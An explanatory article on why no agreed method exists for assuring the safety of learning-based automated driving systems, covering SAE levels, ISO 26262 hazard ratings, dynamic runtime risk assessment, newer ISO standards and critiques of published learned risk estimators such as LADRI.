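# Why there is no agreed method for showing that learning-based self-driving cars are safe

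## What does it mean for a car to assess risk while it drives?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle while the system is on. Developers increasingly build these systems with machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Some systems also continuously estimate how dangerous the situation is and adjust their driving to suit. Car makers have long-established procedures for showing that brakes, airbags and steering electronics are safe, but no agreed procedure for a driving system that has learned its behaviour. Showing that such a system is safe is even harder when it also estimates risk.

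### Automation levels and operating conditions

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. Its publisher, SAE International, is an association of engineers that publishes vehicle standards. J3016's definition of the driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

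SAE sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, but the human driver must supervise throughout. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may ask a person to take over, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 4 system needs no such person. If a part fails or conditions change too much, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition", for instance on the shoulder. A Level 5 system, as the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA describes it, would do the same on all roads and in all conditions. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

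Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, question the Level 3 handover from car to driver. They note that a driver who has stopped watching the road may need more time to resume driving than current perception software can look ahead. They consider it a cleaner concept not to rely on the driver at all.

An SAE level describes who has which role by design, whatever happens in practice. In SAE's own example, someone who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Because a level doesn't grade safety, a badly built Level 4 system is still Level 4.

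The level also means little without the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. SAE's examples include a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts along a fixed route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public. Any claim that an ADS is safe is therefore a claim about a particular ODD, which can change. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes deployments that start small, local and slow and can expand over a vehicle's life to include entirely different capabilities.

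Even an ADS with rigid limits has to make some judgements on the road. SAE gives the example of a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When they fade again for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The system's developers could not have determined in advance which faded stretch would require this.

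### Modular and end-to-end designs

*Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes the car industry's common understanding of an ADS as "sense-plan-act". Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. A planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test the parts of this modular system separately, and a person can understand and check the information that passes between them, such as a pedestrian 12 m ahead who is walking to the left.

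Any stage in the chain may be a learned component. Perception usually is, because it is hard to specify by hand how to detect a human in a camera image, as Schneider and colleagues point out. Learning has also given good results in planning.

End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained model that turns sensor data into a path or directly into controls. Training can then improve the driving as a whole, and no information is lost between modules. But the model need not contain anything that an engineer could read as "pedestrian" or "12 m". Many designs combine the two approaches by using a single model that also produces a readable list of objects. Most measures of risk start from quantities such as the distance to the car in front. A modular system already calculates these, but a pure end-to-end system needs additional software to supply them.

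### Rating risk before the car is sold

Engineers ordinarily use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. ISO 26262, the main car-safety standard, similarly defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm, according to the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*.

The standard turns this idea into a procedure, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways in which a function could misbehave, pair each with the driving situations in which it might do so, and give every pairing three ratings:

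- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the misbehaviour would matter, from E0 to E4.
- Controllability is how easily the driver or others involved could still prevent the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Exposure and controllability together stand in for likelihood. A lookup table then converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the standard, defines this as one of four levels, from A to D, that set how demanding the safety measures must be, with D the most stringent. For hazards that rate at least 1 on every scale, using the table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7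 gives A, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Loss of braking on all four wheels is a standard example of D, and loss of the rear brakes alone rates C.

All of this happens at design time, before the vehicle goes on sale. For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018) applies the standard's concept phase, which comes before detailed design, to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. The ratings must then hold for every later trip, in any weather and traffic, so the engineers assume the worst. Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, say these worst-case assumptions about the surroundings are why automated vehicles cannot yet use their full performance.

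### Moving the assessment to the road

Dynamic risk assessment means estimating, while driving, how dangerous the present situation or a planned action is. It moves part of the work from design time to runtime, when the vehicle is operating. The estimate still depends on likelihood and severity, but for one situation rather than a whole class of them. For example, a moment of unwanted braking is almost harmless on an empty road but may kill someone when a truck is close behind. A HARA has to rate that fault as if the truck were there, whereas a runtime estimate can take account of whether it is.

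Schneider and colleagues find the same three steps in every version of the technique. The system first observes features of the situation that affect risk, such as distances and speeds, and in richer versions the weather, road layout and traffic rules. It then predicts how these features will change, using a set of assumptions. Finally, it rates the risk of the predicted situation. Engineers still have to choose the features, assumptions and rating model beforehand, so their design-time work shifts from rating situations to building the system that rates them.

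The simplest ratings are two ratios that traffic engineers have used for decades:

time headway = gap ÷ own speed

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

The gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed is the car's speed minus that vehicle's speed. Headway is the time the car would take to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now. Time to collision is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed. Headway and time to collision can differ greatly. If a car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, its headway is a sixth of a second, which is reckless, but its time to collision is infinite because the closing speed is zero.

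Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 30 m behind another at 15 m/s. Its headway is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 s. Its closing speed is 5 m/s, so its time to collision is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 s, which sounds comfortable. Now let the leader brake at 6 m/s², a hard stop. After t seconds the gap is 30 − 5t − 3t², and this reaches zero at about 2.4 s. The observed features are identical in both cases. Only the projection has changed, and other projections from the same starting point give other answers again:

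| Assumed future | Time to contact | Closing speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither car changes speed | 6 s | 5 m/s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², own car does nothing | 2.4 s | 19.6 m/s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², own car does the same after 1 s | 3.1 s | 7.4 m/s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², own car does the same after 0.5 s | no contact | – |
| Leader swerves aside and uncovers a stopped truck in its place, own car does nothing | 1.5 s | 20 m/s |

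The right-hand column indicates severity, which neither ratio measures. A collision at 5 m/s dents bumpers, but one at 20 m/s can kill. In the two rows where both cars brake, the outcome depends on the follower's reaction time. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower avoids contact only if it starts braking within about 0.77 s. A car therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own abilities to estimate the danger around it.

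The stopped-truck example is adapted from Wolf. In his version, the following car obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for safe distances, so it keeps a proper gap to the vehicle in front. That vehicle changes lanes at the last moment, leaving the car too close to the stopped truck to brake in time. With the numbers above, the car would need 33 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s², even if it reacted instantly, and it has 30 m.

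Wolf anticipates the objection that the specification was simply poor and someone should add the missing case. He answers that specifications will always be incomplete because circumstances and technology change. This is a fair point, but it also counts against his own remedy. A runtime estimator can predict the truck only if its makers gave it a way to do so, such as detecting the brake lights two cars ahead or treating a blocked view as a danger in itself.

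### Why engineers want it

Worst-case limits take up road space and lengthen journeys. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s and the follower takes 1 s to react. A designer who must fix one distance for all conditions might assume that the leader can brake at 8 m/s² while the follower, on worn tyres, manages only 4 m/s². The follower then needs 70 m to stop and the leader only 25 m, so the gap has to be 45 m. If the follower can establish that its own brakes and tyres are as good as the leader's, 20 m is enough. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a 45 m gap, and the follower has to drop back each time.

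Schneider and colleagues criticize RSS because its distances depend on parameters that developers set in advance. They say that people break the resulting rules quite often in ordinary driving, and that a car that follows them may drive too cautiously, which may even reduce safety. They propose adjusting the parameters to the situation, which they expect would also help when a vehicle develops a fault. A vehicle with a minor fault could keep driving where the fault poses little risk, whereas a worst-case rule would make it stop. It could also reduce the risk, for instance by slowing down.

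These are reasons to want the technique, but they are not yet evidence that it works. Schneider's group and Wolf both work at Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that develops it, and both papers argue from examples rather than measurements on the road. The technique also reduces the safety margin. In the calculation above, the car recovers 25 m of road that had served as a margin, and nothing replaces that margin if the runtime estimate of tyres and brakes is wrong.

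The risk estimate can also make the car too cautious again. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a system should rate risk as high whenever its perception is uncertain. But they add that measured uncertainty is in many cases so high that the car would react too often, and they point to work that addresses this by combining the uncertainty over several time steps.

### Two places where learning enters

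A self-driving car can use machine learning in its driving function, which chooses what the car does, in its risk estimator, which rates how dangerous that is, or in both. For example, a trained end-to-end driver can run alongside a simple time-to-collision formula, while a planner made of hand-written rules can use a neural network trained to predict crashes. The models that Schneider's group lists for risk estimation range from simple logical rules through Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilities that can be specified by experts or learned from data) to deep neural networks.

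The driving function and the risk estimator fail in different ways. When the driving function is wrong, the car does something dangerous. An estimator that rates danger too low lets the car continue into a dangerous situation, and one that rates it too high causes needless braking, which is a hazard to whoever is behind. Judging them also takes different evidence. People can judge driving by watching it, but to judge an estimator they must compare its ratings with how situations turned out. The most important outcome is a crash, and crashes are rare, so there are few cases to compare.

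The driving function and the risk assessment may also fail together. In the architecture that Schneider and colleagues propose, both rely on the same perception system. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, neither the planned path nor the estimate of its danger accounts for that person. Wolf lists this dependence among the open problems. Whether a separate safeguard can avoid it depends on what that safeguard can sense for itself.

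### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification and validation are two parts of showing that such a system is safe. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. If the specification requires the estimator to compute time to collision, a tester can enter a gap of 30 m, a speed of 20 m/s for the following car and 15 m/s for the leading car, and confirm that the answer is 6 s. Validation checks that the system is safe in real use. An estimator that always passes the tester's check can still fail validation, because real leading cars brake and swerve. Even verification is difficult for learned components. Schneider and colleagues find neither a complete specification to check against nor adequate means of analysing the trained model.

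Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It draws on verification and validation, but it must also explain why their results cover situations nobody tested. Regulators now ask for this confidence in broad terms. UN News (2026) describes a UN regulation that requires manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver.

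An independent assessor can read a finished hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and dispute any of its ratings before the first car is sold. With dynamic risk assessment, most of the ratings don't exist until the car is on the road, where it will produce millions of them in situations that no one has written down. The assessor therefore has to decide in advance whether to trust the procedure that will produce them.

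## Why do existing car-safety standards not settle the matter?

A HARA is only the first stage of ISO 26262. The rest of the standard describes how engineers get from a list of rated hazards to software that an assessor has good reason to trust. This process works well for conventional code, but it depends on features that learned components lack. Since 2022 ISO has published three further documents that deal with parts of the problem, but none gives a complete method for showing that an ADS is safe.

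### From a hazard to tested code

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system. One example that suits ISO 26262 well is a lane-keeping system that could turn the wheel so hard that the car leaves its lane. The driver could not prevent this even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so the hazard is rated ASIL D.

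Engineers address the hazard by setting a safety goal for the whole vehicle, in this case that the system must never steer harder than a driver can correct. They refine the goal into requirements for the system's functions, then for its technical design, and finally for its hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL D rating. At the lowest level, a requirement might be "if the requested steering torque is above 3 newton-metres, apply 3".

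A programmer can write this in a few lines. A reviewer can check that the lines match the rule, and a tester can request 2.9, 3.1 and 50 newton-metres and check the output. Other testers then check the assembled system and the whole car. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, in which an assessor can trace a piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

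This approach relies on the principle that a rigorous enough process leaves few enough errors, not on measurements of how often the finished software fails. Werling and colleagues note that there is still no broadly accepted statistical way to validate software reliability, so confidence in even conventional code comes from methods that have worked in past projects. Learned components have a much shorter record, and engineers cannot apply many of these methods to them.

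### A pedestrian detector in the same chain

A driverless car in a city might detect pedestrians with a neural network trained on camera images. One hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone in its path. The injuries could be fatal (S3), the car meets pedestrians all the time (E4), and a person who hasn't seen the car cannot jump aside (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is classified as ASIL D.

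The safety goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians. At 20 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 43 m to stop. Engineers might therefore require the network to detect every pedestrian within 50 m and estimate the distance to within 1 m, an example used by Werling and colleagues.

The engineers must next specify what counts as a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki explain why this specification cannot be complete. A standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out wheelchair users and anyone half hidden by a parked van. Nearly all pedestrians are under 8 feet tall, but this doesn't distinguish them from other objects such as letterboxes. The first description also relies on words such as "leg" and "arm", which are just as hard to define in pixels.

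Training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every possible input, while a training set is finite and may contain few of the most dangerous cases. Training also does not count as verification, since it only fits the model to the examples.

Salay and Czarnecki advise developers to use a learned component only where a programmed one cannot do the job. For example, engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and meet that requirement with laser scanners, radar and conventional code. This covers pedestrians who are already in the road. But a car should also slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run out, and for that it has to tell a child from a lamp post.

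*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that if a complete specification is impossible, engineers can at least check how well their data cover the expected situations. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, engineers at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, developed this idea in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018). They found no widely accepted quality-assurance techniques for safety-critical machine learning, and proposed that developers design the test data to match the conditions in which the car will drive, instead of setting aside a random share of the data they have collected. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required accuracy, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on a fine day and 85% on a rainy night.

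In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) argued that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness (giving the same answer when the input changes slightly). They judged that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness undermined conventional measures of software quality most.

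A table of conditions and accuracies gives an assessor more to check than a training set alone. But the accuracies are averages. A network could recognise 90% of pedestrians on fine days and still miss every wheelchair user, unless someone had listed wheelchairs separately. Adding conditions soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 yes-or-no conditions produce over a million combinations. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 known risks for computer vision alone.

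Engineers also lack a readable link between the requirement and the finished component. A reviewer can point to the line of code that limits the steering torque, but the network consists of millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki estimated what this costs by going through the standard's verification and testing methods and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it:

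| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, but without a specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specified, but not readable | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These figures are counts of methods and do not measure how much less safe the component would be.

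Suppose testers find that the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The camera and processor work correctly, and the miss results from the network's training, so nothing has malfunctioned. Under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, engineers are supposed to correct every error they identify. In conventional code, they can often change the faulty line and leave the rest alone. To correct this error, they would have to retrain the network with more pictures of dark coats, which may alter its response to any other picture. Machine-learning engineers call this "Change Anything Change Everything", a principle that Kuwajima and colleagues recommend designing around.

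Retraining can reduce the misses but not eliminate them. Werling and colleagues say that no current perception system can meet the 50 m requirement every time. They also say that ISO 26262 is hard to apply to a component that will always have some chance of error, unless the error comes from random hardware failure.

An end-to-end design has no separate pedestrian detector to which engineers could assign the 50 m requirement. Salay and Czarnecki limit their adaptation of ISO 26262 to learned components inside a conventional architecture.

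### Controllability without a driver

Cars at Level 2 already use learned perception, and the existing standards work for them because a driver supervises. In the lane-keeping example, the torque limit prevents violent steering. The driver can easily correct gentle drifting, so it usually needs no ASIL. The maker has to show only that it is rare enough, perhaps once in 1,000 hours, and Werling and colleagues say that test drives can show this. From Level 3 upwards, the maker cannot count on the driver to react in time, so the perception system must be far more reliable.

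Removing the driver also makes the ratings less informative. An event rated S3 and E4 is ASIL B if it is simple to control and ASIL D if it is difficult or impossible to control. If engineers rate every event in a driverless car as uncontrollable, the controllability rating no longer distinguishes a car with a good backup system from one with none.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose splitting controllability in two. Several of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Transferability is the car's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable backup). Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the car will do, from P0 to P3. It depends on four measures, such as whether the turn signals agree with the car's movements,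 and the worst of the four decides the class. The two classes combine as follows:

controllability = T + penalty, up to a maximum of 3

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with a seamless backup but erratic driving (T0 and P3) therefore gets C2, which would mean ASIL C for an event rated S3 and E4. The paper also lists a stricter rule that takes the worse class, which would give the same car C3 and ASIL D. Shinde and colleagues call their own rule illustrative, and they offer the result as evidence to supplement the standard's classification, not replace it. They also want separate evidence for different driving conditions, since a truck designed to stop on the shoulder cannot do so where the shoulder is blocked.

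This would give credit for good backup systems, but it helps most with failures that the car detects. A network that misses a pedestrian signals no error, so nothing triggers the backup unless another sensor detects the pedestrian.

BMW's framework replaces the ratings with numbers. For a brief event such as a pedestrian stepping out, it calculates:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

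The probability of collision replaces controllability. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 hours. If the car fails to brake, it hits the person half the time, and 30% of those collisions cause severe injury. If the developers allow this situation to cause one severe injury in 100 million hours, the car can fail to brake for about one in 15,000 such pedestrians and still meet the target. Such a target allows the detector to err sometimes. But engineers need data for every factor, and to comply with ISO 26262, they must still translate the numbers back into classes of severity, exposure and controllability.

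### Danger without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the design that cause danger although nothing has broken. The pedestrian in the dark coat is a case of this kind. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, summarise what the standard requires. Developers must identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose an insufficiency, such as dusk combined with dark clothing. They must then reduce the risk, test the scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and show that the residual risk is acceptable. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with the pedestrian detector:

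| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Testers have confirmed that the network detects a pedestrian crossing in daylight | Testers have found that it misses dark coats at dusk |
| Unknown | It would detect someone in a carnival costume, but nobody has tried | It would miss someone carrying a mattress, but nobody has tried |

The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe areas. Once someone discovers the problem with mattresses, the developers can retrain the network or restrict the ODD. But they cannot list the unsafe situations nobody has discovered, so they need another way to argue that the unknown unsafe area is small.

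The standard also calls for developers of systems at Level 3 and above to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues consider it vague on how to do this, so they developed their own method. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the car fails to brake, in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

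This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be about ten times higher. BMW's full framework includes an analysis of such dependence, and the company used the framework to obtain regulatory approval. The approved system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, a much narrower ODD than city driving.

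ISO 21448 similarly sets only high-level requirements for the safety case a developer must provide, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The paper describes a learned emergency-braking system for avoiding pedestrians, tested in a simulator. The project used a separate framework, AMLAS, to build its safety argument.

### Standards for AI and for automated driving

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers must build an assurance argument, derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data, verify and validate the result, and keep checking it in operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the requirements should draw on, including a definition of the possible inputs and any insufficiencies that appear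 on the road. Developers may also adjust requirements that the AI system cannot meet, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). For instance, if the pedestrian detector worked only up to 35 m at night, they could accept that range and make the car drive more slowly after dark.

The document leaves hazard analysis to the older standards, so it doesn't solve the controllability problem. ISO says it also doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, although pedestrian detectors commonly use them. Werling and colleagues add that it assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit among the components, the step they found missing from ISO 21448. Hodge and colleagues conclude that the document specifies what developers must achieve but not how they can verify, quantify or validate it in practice.

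Existing standards fall further short for newer kinds of AI, such as large language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines these models in vehicles, where a slow answer could delay steering, and finds that both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer incomplete solutions.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers a whole ADS at Level 3 or 4, from design to operation after deployment. It tells developers to define a criterion for acceptable risk, but ISO presents the quantitative criteria as "example solutions", so developers have to choose and justify their own. An annex on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving is for information only. According to ISO, the document exempts any ADS already in operation or under development when it came out in April 2025, so it does not cover the robotaxis then on the road.

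### Why the standards stop short of a method

ISO/PAS 8800 is deliberately short on detail. Its introduction says "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. ISO instead offers principles from which each project can build its own argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is also non-prescriptive.

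This caution is reasonable because techniques go out of date. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki suggested that engineers could partly specify pedestrians with a Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as a set of connected parts. Neural networks have since displaced that technique, and a standard that required it would now be holding developers back. ISO's documents have also aged quickly. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publication, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. More specific advice can be published separately, where it is easier to replace. For example, the British standards body BSI published Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a month after ISO/PAS 8800.

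But fast-changing technology is only part of the explanation. In April 2024, specialists in cars, aviation, machine learning and safety met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to discuss what was still missing from methods for assuring safety. Their report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), says that conventional hardware and software have fault models, which are tested theories of how things go wrong. Engineers know that metal fatigues and that programmers forget cases, so they know what to check. Learned models have no comparable theory, so a standards committee could not have prescribed a proven method in 2024.

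The participants also found no settled way to connect an engineer's idea of a pedestrian with the pixel patterns a network uses, to trace requirements into training data, or to infer a vehicle's safety from the accuracy of its components. They said that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how much residual risk is acceptable. They didn't want to discard existing practice, since safety is a property of the whole system and much of systems engineering still applies. But they recommended gaining experience with learned models in less critical functions first.

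A standard could set a minimum amount of evidence without prescribing a technique. Under ISO's present approach, one developer might test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 people and another on 10 million, and each could argue that its number was enough for its project. The assessor would have to judge both arguments without an agreed minimum.

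## How well do learned risk estimators work?

ISO's documents leave developers to make their own case for some components, including learned risk estimators. Researchers have tested these estimators mostly in simulators and on recorded traffic. Reported results range from barely better than always giving the same answer to nearly perfect, but the highest scores measure how closely a model reproduces a formula, not how well it predicts harm.

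### A network trained on game images

Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to rate danger directly from camera images. The images came from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V because real driving was unlikely to supply enough. Two virtual cameras sat 16 cm apart on a car's bonnet so that software could work out distances by comparing their views. After discarding about 3.5% of the image pairs as faulty, the team had 106,170 usable scenes.

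Each scene needed a risk value for the network to reproduce. Feth and colleagues used the inverse of time headway, capped it at 20 and divided it by 20 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A headway of 0.238 s, for example, gives 1 ÷ 0.238 ÷ 20 = 0.21. They knew this overstates the danger, since it treats the other vehicle as stationary. But more realistic measures rate far fewer scenes as dangerous, so the network would have needed many more images to learn from enough dangerous ones.

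To test the network as an alarm, they counted every scene with a headway below 1.5 s as critical:

| | Critical scenes | Uncritical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's rating: critical | 67,052 | 19,069 |
| Network's rating: uncritical | 9,737 | 10,312 |

This gives an accuracy of 72.87%, but always answering "critical" would have scored 72.3%, because 76,789 of the scenes were critical. The network missed 12.7% of the critical scenes and raised a false alarm in 65% of the uncritical ones. When it rated a scene as uncritical, it was wrong almost half the time. The table covers the whole data set, including the 70% of images used for training, so the results on new images may well be worse.

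On the test images alone, the mean squared error was 0.0147, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. The 1.5 s threshold that separates critical scenes from uncritical ones lies at 0.033 on that scale, so the typical error was more than three times as large as the threshold.

Feth and colleagues judged the network far from usable in a safety-critical role. They traced many of its errors to a mismatch between the images and the labels. The formula counted the nearest vehicle even when it was beside the car and outside the camera's view. In one scene the formula gave 0.75 because of a vehicle that had just left the picture, while the network gave 0.39, a reasonable value for the vehicle still visible ahead. A better network could not have corrected this, because the image didn't show the vehicle the formula had counted.

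### SINADRA's model of causes

Time headway also doesn't account for why other drivers suddenly brake or swerve. Schneider and colleagues explain that in earlier work, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE deliberately left out road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users so that the same measure would work everywhere. SINADRA, the framework that Reich and Trapp proposed in 2020, adds these causes back and links them to their effects in a Bayesian network.

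Suppose the car in front is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its driver brakes hard 80% of the time if someone is about to cross, and 2% of the time otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that someone is about to cross, the chance of hard braking is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%

If the following car's camera then detects a person at the kerb, the chance that someone is about to cross might rise to 60%, and the same calculation would give 48.8%. The time to collision would not change, because the car in front has not yet braked. SINADRA's software turns such predictions into a range of possible paths for the other vehicle and uses them to rate the risk of a collision.

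An engineer can read and dispute each probability in the model, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. But the model cannot account for a cause that nobody included. Schneider and colleagues list as unsolved both how to identify the relevant risk factors and how to combine them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations. The evidence for SINADRA so far consists of demonstrations, including one in a simulator where it estimated the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake.

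Other studies have compared similar models with simulated crashes. *ReSonAte* (2021) built an estimator from diagrams that link threats, safeguards and consequences, and found that its estimates correlated strongly with collisions in a driving simulator. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimator that always gave half the true probability would also correlate perfectly with it. The paper left confidence bounds on the estimates for future work. A later Bayesian model for lane changes, in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025), reduced crashes more than conventional approaches, especially at high speed. Its inputs include time to collision, so it too builds on the older measures.

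### LADRI and the 99.9% score

Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024), in *LADRI*, proposed that a car predict two of the HARA ratings, severity and controllability, from its own sensor data as it drives. They illustrated the idea with a car that accelerates or brakes when it shouldn't. They called the predictions accurate but gave no error rates, and they acknowledged that a neural network cannot show how it reaches its ratings.

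Patel's dissertation, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, defended in December 2024, developed the idea in much more detail. Patel tested it on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control following another vehicle on a highway. Every 0.1 s, the simulation supplied data for eight features: the times to collide, to escape sideways and to stop; the minimum distance needed to avoid a crash, a recommended safety distance and the stopping distance; the deceleration needed to avoid a crash; and the car's kinetic energy. Patel left out the third HARA rating by treating every situation as very common (E4).

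The models also needed a correct answer for each moment. Patel derived it from three of the eight features, with thresholds found by trial and error in the simulator:

| Level | Time to collision | Minimum distance to avoid a crash | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 s or more | 30 m or more | up to 1 m/s² |
| 1 | 10 to 15 s | 20 to 30 m | 1 to 3 m/s² |
| 2 | 5 to 10 s | 10 to 20 m | 3 to 5 m/s² |
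| 3 | under 5 s | under 10 m | over 5 m/s² |

The severity label is the worse of the first two levels, and the controllability label is the worse of the last two. For example, a car with a time to collision of 6 s gets at least S2 even if contact would only dent bumpers. Unlike the severity rating in a HARA, Patel's severity label mostly reflects how soon a collision could happen. It does not use kinetic energy, the feature most closely related to injury.

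Patel trained and tested four kinds of model on scenario S1, in which a 1,500 kg car drives along an S-shaped road with good grip and no failures. The goal was an accuracy of at least 99%:

| Model | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 99.92% | 99.89% |
| Random forest | 99.92% | 99.89% |
| Support vector machine | 99.37% | 99.07% |
| Neural network | 91.02% | 86.90% |

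These scores are weak evidence of how well the models estimate danger on the road. The models received the three features from which Patel had calculated the labels, so they only had to learn the table of thresholds. The two best methods both use decision trees, which split data at thresholds. Patel also found that minimum distance and time to collision most influenced the boosted trees' predictions of severity. For controllability, minimum distance stood out, while the deceleration needed had a steadier influence. Patel took this as support for the importance of these features, but the labels were calculated from them, so they would probably have appeared important whatever actually causes injuries.

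The labels may also contain an error. Patel's minimum distance formula gives the gap a car needs to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. A larger required gap should mean more danger, but the table treats larger values as safer. For example, if two cars travel at 30 m/s, one 5 m behind the other, the required gap is about 140 m with the dissertation's constants. Because their speeds match, time to collision is infinite and no deceleration is needed, so the rear car gets the lowest ratings, S0 and C0, despite following much too closely. Two cars travelling at 2 m/s need a gap of only about 7.6 m, which gives them the highest ratings, S3 and C3.

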